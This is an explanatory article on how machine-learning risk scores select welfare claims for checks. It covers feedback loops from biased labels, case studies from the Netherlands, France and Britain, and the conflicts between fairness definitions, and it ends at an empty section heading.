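*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, follows the usual design. A model is trained on cases that staff have already checked, and learns how errors relate to facts such as household size, income, housing costs and the time since the last approval. It then estimates the probability of error in every current case. Staff start with the highest score and work down the list as far as their hours allow, though even a case near the top may contain no error. In a working system, the new findings are usually added to the training data, so this year's scores influence which examples next year's model learns from.

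Suppose a welfare office pays 10,000 people on the east side of a city and 10,000 on the west side, and 10% of claims on each side contain an error. The office has always checked twice as many claims from the east side as from the west, picking them at random within each side.

| | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
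| Errors found | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found, as a share of all claims | 2% | 1% |
| Errors found, as a share of checked claims | 10% | 10% |

What a model learns from this depends on how the office labels the 17,000 claims that nobody checked. If it counts them as clean, then

recorded error rate = share of claims checked × error rate among checked claims

which is 20% × 10% = 2% in the east and 10% × 10% = 1% in the west. The model scores people in the east twice as high. If the office divides its next 3,000 checks in proportion to the scores, it will again make 2,000 and 1,000 checks and find 200 and 100 errors, which will look like confirmation. If it checks only the highest scores, all 3,000 checks go to the east side, and the next labels show 3% against 0%.

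Using lists of known offenders can lead to the same mistake. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) tested a score for American health-care providers against official lists of sanctioned providers, but did not use the lists to calculate the score. Such lists cover only the misconduct that authorities had the capacity and procedures to pursue, so a provider's absence from them does not prove innocence.

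If the office trains only on the 3,000 claims it checked, the error rate is 10% on both sides, and the model learns no difference between them. Checking one group more often is therefore not enough to bias such a model. Bias arises when the checked claims are unusual in ways that differ between groups. Suppose staff check the most suspicious claims first, and on each side the first 1,000 checks find errors in 15% of claims and the next 1,000 in 5%. The east side, with 2,000 checks, averages 10%, and the west side, with 1,000, averages 15%. A model trained on these results will rate the west side, which was checked less, as riskier.

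Chance can also have lasting effects. If 10% of claims contain errors in both the east and the west, the first random checks might still find errors in 11% of eastern claims and 9% of western ones. An office that checks only the highest scores will then send every later inspection east. Those inspections bring the eastern estimate down towards 10%, which is still above 9%. The western estimate is never corrected because nobody inspects claims there, much as lenders never see how refused applicants would have repaid.

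### The Dutch childcare benefit model

Toeslagen, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax office, pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a model to choose which new applications and changes staff should check before payment. The official aim was to catch mistakes before parents built up a large debt.

The label was whether an application was correct. According to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, the first examples came mostly from applications that staff had already checked by hand. Later Toeslagen added findings on applications that the model had selected, along with some that it had picked at random. The features included income, age, benefit debts, number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and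 the distance between home and childcare.

The trained model was a scorecard, and the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight versions of it. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Toeslagen told the authority that staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and then the next highest scores, while an employee described a list of the top 100. Either way, the number of checks depended on how many staff were free, so staffing could determine whether an application was paid at once or held for a check.

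One feature recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, some of whom struggled with the forms. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers differed by nine points. The law makes the benefit depend on lawful residence, but the model had no feature for that. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister.

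The Ministerie van Financiën reports that the nationality feature lost influence as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. By October 2018 it no longer helped to predict errors in childcare claims, and Toeslagen removed it. This does not fit the simplest version of the feedback loop, but it is what one would expect from a model trained on checked cases, where a wrongly suspected person's correct application becomes evidence in favour of similar people. The correction took five years, though, and the people who supplied the evidence had their payments delayed. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) revealed that the model also used another feature tied to origin, the age of a person's citizen number, which Toeslagen's own documents described as a way to tell how long somebody had been in the country.

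From 2014 to 2019, staff checked the childcare or rent benefits of about 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among them. This is partly because low-income households receive the largest benefits, but the ministry accepted that it could not rule out bias.

### What the recovery rules did

The model became notorious because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office wrongly pursued parents for large repayments. The model's direct effect was only to put an application on a list, which delayed a new benefit or a requested increase, sometimes by months. An employee then decided whether the application met the legal conditions, without knowing its score or why it had been selected.

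The financial ruin came from how staff applied the law until the end of 2019. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they could stop and reclaim childcare benefit if some information was missing or if parents had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution. If a family received €12,000 and left €200 of its own share unpaid, a proportionate rule might have cost it a few hundred euros, but the strict practice could cost it the full €12,000. Staff also wrongly corrected benefits when the office lost documents or failed to register them.

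If families had been selected at random, the same rule would have sent these bills to other families. A lenient rule would mostly have meant a delay for the families the model selected. The combination was worse than either alone because the model directed a punishing procedure at people who had little money to pay. The model did not select all the victims. A separate team investigated childcare agencies suspected of organised fraud, starting from tips by the police and other bodies. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that those investigations had not used the risk scores, but corrected itself four months later, saying that staff had added the scores to the files.

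The strict rules may also have made the labels less reliable. If a parent's papers went missing and the office recorded the application as incorrect, the next model could learn that similar parents make false claims. When Toeslagen began to design a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse its old examples of correct and incorrect applications.

### Rotterdam's model, taken apart

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its about 30,000 welfare recipients, and usually investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores. Some people only had to show bank statements, while others had a home visit in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

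Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the system. After nearly two years of requests, the city handed over the code and the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each feature instead, but the file with the charts turned out to contain the data too, without names or addresses.

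The model was trained on people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". It used gradient boosting, with 500 trees of up to nine questions each. Its 315 features included age, sex, debts, addiction, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on appearance. About 20 features concerned language.

About half the people in the training data had the fraud label, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city investigated at random. The city used only the ranking of the scores, so this gap would not change who was investigated if it inflated everyone's score in the same way. But the city found its cases in several ways, including anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at one type of person, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues give an example in which tips uncover fraud more often than campaigns do.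 If a larger share of the women than of the men in the data came from tips, the model would associate being a woman with fraud, even if men and women committed fraud equally often.

The training data also underrepresented young people. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have contained about 880. Yet age had almost three times the influence of any other feature in the model, and younger people got higher scores.

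To isolate the effect of a feature, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the data, changed that feature for everybody and compared the scores. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people when everyone was set to poor Dutch as when everyone was set to good Dutch. Setting everyone to female instead of male raised the number by a quarter. Parents were overrepresented among the flagged by a factor of 1.7, but setting everyone to have one child gave a factor of only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents share. Changing several features together had a larger effect. The model was more than five times as likely to flag people when they were given the profile of a migrant mother as when they were given the profile of a single Dutch man.

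These tests show what raised a person's score, but not whether the increase was justified. The city withheld the fraud labels, so Braun and colleagues could not check whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. They did see the city's own evaluation, in which the model performed 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a problem with 21% of people, checks based on the model would find one with about 32%, so about two in three investigations would find nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the accuracy curve for them, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

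Rotterdam's code contained a test for overrepresented groups, but the city confirmed it had not used the test. The city says it changed the model's features four times because of concerns about bias before suspending the model in 2021. It has since acknowledged that Dutch language skills are an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background.

### The French family benefits score

The French agency for family benefits, CNAF, has used a score since the 2010s to help local offices choose whom to check. An application to France's highest administrative court, published by the social workers' association ANAS, describes a monthly score for each claimant that also draws on data about partners and children. In an earlier version, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale, each feature had a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, and the sum was converted into a score from 0 to 1. The coefficients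 appear to be logistic regression weights, in which case the largest multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

The label is narrower than in the Dutch systems. The model is designed to detect overpayments, although a claimant's mistake can also lead to an underpayment. When its ethics committee asked about this in October 2025, CNAF answered that claimants and local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. Out of 1,000 errors of each kind, 100 underpayments and 600 overpayments would remain, so checks could find more overpayments. Targeting overpayments therefore makes sense for an agency that wants to correct its accounts, but the score does not help find people who never receive what they are owed.

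CNAF left gender and nationality out of both its old and new models, and cites this to support its claim that neither discriminates directly. Its opponents object to the effects. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement by a coalition that is suing the agency, reports that the national rights ombudsman, in observations sent to the court, confirmed serious discrimination. The coalition also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to the anti-racism network ENAR, recognised the discriminatory effects.

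CNAF has used a new model since January 2026, partly because claimants' errors had changed. Payslips now show the exact income figure that claimants must declare, which CNAF says radically changes the mistakes people make when claiming income support. A model trained on the old errors would still flag claims based on confusion that the new payslips had cleared up. The agency published the new model's source code and says it excluded the most sensitive or contestable features. But the lawsuit concerns a decision made under the 2018 model. In February 2026, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that it still had not received that model's features and weights.

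The score is one of several tools CNAF uses to detect fraud. Checks selected by the score account for 26% of the fraud detected, less than the 30% found by a national unit for high-value fraud (CNAF, 2026).

### What a random sample can correct

The main technical remedy for the feedback loop is to check some claims at random, whatever their score. Take the invented office again, in the year when it sends all 3,000 checks to the east side. It now adds a random 2% of the 17,000 remaining claims, which is 140 in the east and 200 in the west. These checks find 14 and 20 errors. Every claim in this sample had a one in fifty chance of selection, so each stands for 50:

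East: 300 + 14 × 50 = 1,000 errors

West: 0 + 20 × 50 = 1,000 errors

With 340 extra checks, the office learns that the two sides err equally often. The estimate is rough, since 200 checks in the west could easily have found anywhere from 12 to 28 errors. A model with hundreds of features would need far more cases to learn anything about small groups.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) builds this kind of sampling into the daily running of a payment system. Software approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to staff, but every payment also has a known chance of a random audit. An audit adds work only if the software would otherwise have decided alone. The method also allows for the delay in learning whether a payment was fraudulent, and uses only the labels that have already come in.

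Toeslagen and Rotterdam both mixed random cases with cases selected in other ways. Mixing is harmless if the office knows how likely each case was to be selected and weights it accordingly. Nobody knows those probabilities for cases that came from tips and campaigns, so the safest course is to train on the random cases alone. That is expensive, because about four in five random investigations find nothing, by Rotterdam's figures.

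A random sample makes the labels representative but does not change what they mean. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that recipients must report changes in their circumstances, and that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that debts would not grow. The label therefore covered both people who forgot to mention a new flatmate and people who hid a job. A model trained on a perfect sample would predict this mixture accurately, but investigators would still treat everyone it ranked near the top as a suspected cheat. Separating mistakes from deliberate fraud in the labels would help, but an official would then have to judge each person's intent, and those judgements could also be biased.

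Another problem is that complicated claims are more likely to contain errors. Suppose every item on a form has a 3% chance of being wrong, no matter who fills it in. A claim with two items then contains an error 6% of the time, and one with ten items 26% of the time. A single parent with irregular shifts and three children in different kinds of care has many more items to report than a childless person with a steady wage. The model correctly gives the parent a higher score, even though the parent is just as careful and honest.

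No sampling scheme will change this, but the agency can change what it does after selecting an application. The replacement that Toeslagen tested on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021 used criteria written by staff instead of learned weights. One criterion was a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the applicant doesn't know which figure to enter. The employee knew why the application had been selected, told the applicant and offered help. An agency can also remove the source of the errors, as France tried to do with its payslips.

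### The British models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and a model scores these requests for fraud risk. The model's features are secret, and a transparency record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, discloses only that they describe the claim and that the label comes from the outcomes of past advances.

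The design includes some of the safeguards the Dutch systems lacked. DWP sends staff the requests the model flags mixed with a random sample, which includes some requests with low scores. Staff don't know which are which. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, reports that staff confirm fraud 2.9 times as often among flagged requests as in the random sample. The department describes that sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP samples the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2.

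The assessment compares how often the model refers each group's requests to staff and how often staff then refuse the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. The table gives each figure as a multiple of the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referral correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
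| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Not a UK national | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people over 65 the figures are 49.24 and 0.23, but they made only 0.1% of the requests.)

DWP considers a result good if both numbers are above 1 or both are below it. By this standard, it was satisfied with the figures for couples and people with an illness, but concerned about those for older people and foreigners. The test is strange because couples pass it even though referrals of couples are correct only a quarter as often as referrals of single people, which suggests that the model flags couples too readily. They pass because they are also referred slightly less often. Foreigners fail the test even though referrals of them are about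 as accurate as referrals of UK nationals.

Neither column shows directly how many honest people the model sends for a check. If staff refuse 30% of referred requests from people aged 35 to 44, they refuse about 17% of those from people aged 55 to 65, and the older group has 3.3 times as many mistaken referrals, relative to its size, as the younger group. Under the same assumption, foreigners have 2.3 times as many as UK nationals. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests may resemble those of a particular group even if everyone in that group is honest. That could explain the scores, but honest members of the group still have to wait for the check, which takes a median of one day.

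The department concluded that there were minimal concerns of discrimination, but promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. An internal analysis from February 2024, later obtained by campaigners, had already found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). In August 2026 the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain closed its own inquiry into nationality without further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

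DWP is now extending the approach to people who already receive the benefit. In November 2026 it described a limited live test in which a model helps to select Universal Credit claims for review, and said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026)). The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews look for overpayments, underpayments and fraud in one process. If the model were trained to predict only whether a review would change the payment, a high score could mean that the claimant was cheating or that the department owed the claimant money.

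A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of the referrals were upheld, and how the figures differed between protected groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of the figures and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That wording is compatible with the advances model, which refers requests to an employee for a check before payment.

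Having staff decide protects people, since an employee can approve an honest request that the model has flagged. But it cannot shorten the wait for that decision or find errors in claims that never reach an employee. Dutch staff, too, made every decision on the applications their model selected and did not see the score. The outcome for the families depended on the rules the staff had to apply.

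## Requiring equal treatment, and Amsterdam's test of it

DWP measured how its model treated each group when the model was already in use. An agency can also choose a definition of equal treatment beforehand and adjust the model until it meets that definition. Amsterdam tried this with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias before and during a live trial, and abandoned it in November 2023.

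Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual cases, so it ran Lighthouse's tests on its own records and shared only the totals. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, so small differences between groups mean little.

### What an agency can make equal

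The table describes the first version of Smart Check. An application counts as having something wrong if city staff judged it worth investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

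Each row gives a possible definition of equal treatment. *Equal selection rates* means the model flags the same share of every group. *Equal false positive rates* means people with nothing wrong are equally likely to be flagged, whichever group they belong to. *Equal reliability* means a flag is correct equally often in every group, so an investigator has no reason to take flags on one group more seriously. Amsterdam chose the measure in the last row.

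The model failed all four tests, but the failures did not all disadvantage the same group. It flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even among applicants with nothing wrong, yet a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. People could therefore use these results to argue either that the model was too harsh on non-Dutch applicants or that it was too lenient with them.

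Americans had already debated this over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims were correct, and that the difference in errors followed from the equal reliability.

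### Why the definitions conflict

Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, the share with something wrong. The model flags a share d of those p × N people, which is its *detection rate*, so it makes N × p × d correct flags. If a share v of all its flags is correct, there are (1 − v) / v wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of people with nothing wrong, N × (1 − p), gives Chouldechova's identity:

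false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

The Amsterdam figures can be used to check it. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those with nothing wrong. People with nothing wrong were therefore 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, of the Dutch group, so its base rate was about 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of about 60% for the non-Dutch group. The calculated detection rates are 44% for the Dutch group and 59% for the non-Dutch group.

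Dutch: 0.47 / 0.53 × 0.396 / 0.604 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

Non-Dutch: 0.60 / 0.40 × 0.333 / 0.667 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44

If the city improved the model until, for both groups, two flags in three were right and the detection rate was 50%, the false positive rate would be 22% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. The rates would differ because p / (1 − p) is 1.67 times as large for the non-Dutch group, while the other terms in the formula are the same for both groups. The city could lower the 37% to 22% without making flags less reliable, but the model would then find only 30% of the non-Dutch applications that need investigating, compared with 50% of the Dutch ones.

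Equal selection rates conflict with the other conditions in much the same way. The model flags a share p × d / v of each group, so if detection (d) and reliability (v) are equal across groups, the flagged shares differ in proportion to the base rates (p), here 60 to 47. An agency can avoid the conflict only if the base rates are equal or its flags are never wrong.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova calculated that giving both groups the same false positive rate and the same reliability would mean missing around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Letting reliability differ and equalising the error rates may be better, at least in some cases.

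All of this concerns recorded labels. The COMPAS data cannot include offenders who were never caught, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Amsterdam's labels came from staff, and the city admitted that the labeling was open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to call a foreigner's application suspicious, part of the gap between 47% and 60% reflects their judgement rather than differences in the applications.

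### Before, during or after training

An agency can impose a condition on the training data, on the training itself or on the finished scores.

*Reweighting* changes the data. Lenders use the same word for making approved borrowers stand in for refused ones, but here the aim is to remove the link between group and label. Each past case gets the weight

(share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

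Suppose an office has 1,000 past cases, 480 of which contained an error.

| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, 600 cases | 240 cases, weight 1.20 | 360 cases, weight 0.87 |
| Group B, 400 cases | 240 cases, weight 0.80 | 160 cases, weight 1.30 |

Before weighting, 40% of applications in group A and 60% in group B contain errors. After weighting, the rate is 48% in both groups. Applications with errors from group B therefore count less during training, and correct ones count more. The model is then less likely to associate features common in group B with errors.

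This method brings selection rates closer together, although people often use it to even out errors. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels, taking medical conditions as the motivating case. It narrowed the gap in missed cases, but when a minority had the higher base rate, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. The share of its cases missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra people per 10,000 members of the group, while overall accuracy hardly changed. If doctors had recorded too few of the minority's cases, so that its base rate only looked lower, the same weighting would have pushed in a helpful direction.

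A *constraint* changes the training. Instead of only making its errors as few as possible, the software must do so while keeping the gap between groups below a limit. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, do this with prices:

1. Train a model and measure the gap.
2. If the model flags one group too often, raise the cost of flagging its members and lower the cost of flagging others.
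3. Train again with the new costs, and repeat until the gap is small enough.
4. For each new decision, pick one of the trained models at random.

This method searches directly for a less discriminatory model, which lenders often look for by trial and error. The software needs data on people's groups during training but not when it makes decisions. The random choice in the last step allows a better compromise between accuracy and equality, though two identical applicants may get different answers. The method cannot impose equal reliability, because that condition concerns the people the model flags, and that group changes with every new version of the model.

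*Separate cutoffs* equalise a chosen rate across groups without changing the model. The agency calculates the cutoff score each group needs for the rate to be equal. This is simple and works with a score bought from somebody else, but the agency has to know each applicant's group and openly apply different standards to different groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows that one cutoff per group is enough to equalise false positive rates. To equalise detection rates as well, an agency usually needs two cutoffs for a group and a lottery for people who score between them.

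Requiring equal reliability can rule out a simple score cutoff. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies the requirement to American credit scores. Without any fairness condition, 91% of approved white applicants and 79% of approved Black applicants would repay. The best rule that makes approvals and refusals equally reliable for both groups lowers accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. It would also require the lender to refuse some white applicants while approving others with the same score or a lower one.

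### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Until 2007, Amsterdam's welfare department visited every applicant's home. After that, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first look so that the city would investigate fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents from facing debt collection.

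The city trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. It used an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, as a points card does, so that staff can see what raised a score. The model had 15 features. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register of government software, mentions housing, home address, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement employee, who checked whether it needed investigating, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

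The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city dropped age and some other features in response. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

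The city defined equal treatment as wrongly flagging the same share of each group, counting everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that reliability had more to do with efficiency. The choice is understandable, but it can leave applicants with nothing wrong facing unequal risks. If 15% of each group is wrongly flagged, the base rates above mean that a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong has a 28% chance of being flagged and a non-Dutch one has a 37% chance, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group has nothing wrong. Someone who filled in the form correctly would probably care more about that chance than about the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged.

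To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

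The team then reweighted the training cases by Western and non-Western nationality, much as in the table above. The gap in wrong flags between these groups almost disappeared, but the gap in reliability grew, as expected from Chouldechova's identity. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

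### The live trial

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023 (April to July according to the city's register entry, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

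The excess of flags has a fairly simple explanation. More than half the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", because they came from people the city had already picked out for investigation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A score from such a model is inflated, and the size of the effect follows from Elkan's formula relating the cutoff to the balance of the training data, which *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, gives in its general form:

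w = (1 − t) / t × t₀ / (1 − t₀)

If an analyst multiplies the ratio of positive to negative cases in the training data by w, a cutoff of t₀ on the new scores is equivalent to a cutoff of t on the old ones. Going from 7% to 50% positive cases makes w equal to 93 / 7, or about 13.3. With t₀ = 0.56, t is about 0.09, so a person at Smart Check's cutoff would have had roughly a 9% chance of needing an investigation. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94.

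This illustration takes the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate and assumes that good and bad applications looked the same in the training data as in practice. If the true rate were the Participation Council's 3%, the chance at the cutoff would be about 4%. The correction is routine. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) describes how to recover true probabilities when analysts have deliberately given one label extra weight in training, which distorts scores in the same way.

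Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have fixed the number of flags by raising the cutoff, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reversal may be partly due to reweighting aiming for equal selection rates, while the city measured how often people were wrongly flagged. Suppose the model flags 40% of each group, and its flags are right 60% of the time for Dutch applicants and 70% of the time for non-Dutch applicants, whose base rate is higher. Then 16% of the Dutch group and 12% of the non-Dutch group are wrongly flagged. A reweighting that fully equalized selection rates would therefore produce this kind of reversal. This would not directly explain the change between men and women, because the city did not weight cases by sex.

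Chance may have contributed too. With 1,600 applications, a 22% difference between women and men could easily be due to chance if Smart Check wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, but that would be unlikely if it wrongly flagged one in three.

Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the trial and later told the council that one showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

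Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the project had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, told reporters that returning to them was also a decision, and that it left a biased process in place. That seems right, although the caseworkers at least flagged fewer people. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always maintained that the caseworkers discriminated. De Zwart thought the city should have been looking for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

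### Who gains from an equality condition

Hardt and colleagues make the best-known case for such conditions. They argue that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to, and call this *equal opportunity*. If a refusal counts as a flag, this means equal false positive rates. They prefer it to equal approval rates, which a lender could satisfy by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in another.

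They tested the conditions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for an imagined lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default.

| Condition | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal chances for people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal chances for them, and also for people who would default | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

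With a single cutoff score, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white ones, partly because the scores predicted default less well for them. A lender has little reason to fix this if the group is small. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money when its predictions are poor because it approves more people who default, and it can reduce those losses by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues do not claim that meeting the condition proves a system fair. They construct two cases with identical statistics. The best score relies on something like the language spoken at home in one case and on wealth in the other, and no test based only on decisions and outcomes can distinguish them.

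Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tested separate cutoffs on more recent credit records. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) simulated a generic loan and compared lower-income neighbourhoods with the rest. With one cutoff, 91% of the people who would repay got a loan in better-off areas, compared with 85% in lower-income areas. A lower cutoff for the lower-income areas closed the gap and reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%. A lender that also switched from logistic regression to boosted trees still made more profit than before.

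The lower cutoff also let in more people who would default. Approved repayers rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of the population of lower-income areas, and approved defaulters from 2.3% to 4.1%. Meursault and colleagues count the extra defaulters as worse off, since a default damages their credit. The figures are not quite consistent. In this simulation a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, so 9.6 points more repayers and 1.8 points more defaulters should have raised profit slightly. The finding that some borrowers gain while others lose is therefore more reliable than the estimate of what the lower cutoff costs the lender. The economists also left open whether American law would allow such cutoffs, because neighbourhood is correlated with race.

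Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, argue that equality conditions can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Their main example is screening for diabetes, which earlier research suggests is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. In a sample of 18,000 Americans, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients had a risk above that level. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would need a cutoff of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test that would help them, and some white patients would take time off work for a test they did not need.

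Equalising the share of diabetics whom the screening misses has almost the same effect. With the same cutoff for everyone, doctors would miss 1.7% of white diabetics and fewer than 0.1% of Asian diabetics. Cutoffs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but doctors would then test more white patients at low risk and overlook some Asian patients at fairly high risk. The original difference arose because more white patients had risks near the cutoff, not because doctors held anyone to a different standard.

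The diabetes example is convincing because the cutoff is set where a test begins to benefit the patient, so moving it for either group can only do harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that the right choice is less clear when money is short. They asked 144 Americans how to divide a fixed budget for free rides to court between Black and white residents, and only 19% chose the split that would keep the most people out of jail.

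A welfare check is different again, because the office sets the cutoff for its own purposes and being flagged doesn't help an applicant who made no mistake. Equal false positive rates would protect such applicants in the group with the higher base rate. But if the city did this by setting a higher cutoff for non-Dutch applicants, it would investigate some Dutch applicants while passing over non-Dutch applicants with higher scores, and the Dutch applicants could reasonably object. Missed cases also have different consequences, since a diabetic missed by screening goes untreated, while a welfare applicant whose mistake nobody catches avoids an investigation now but may have to repay the money later.

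## Choosing recipients by how much the grant helps them

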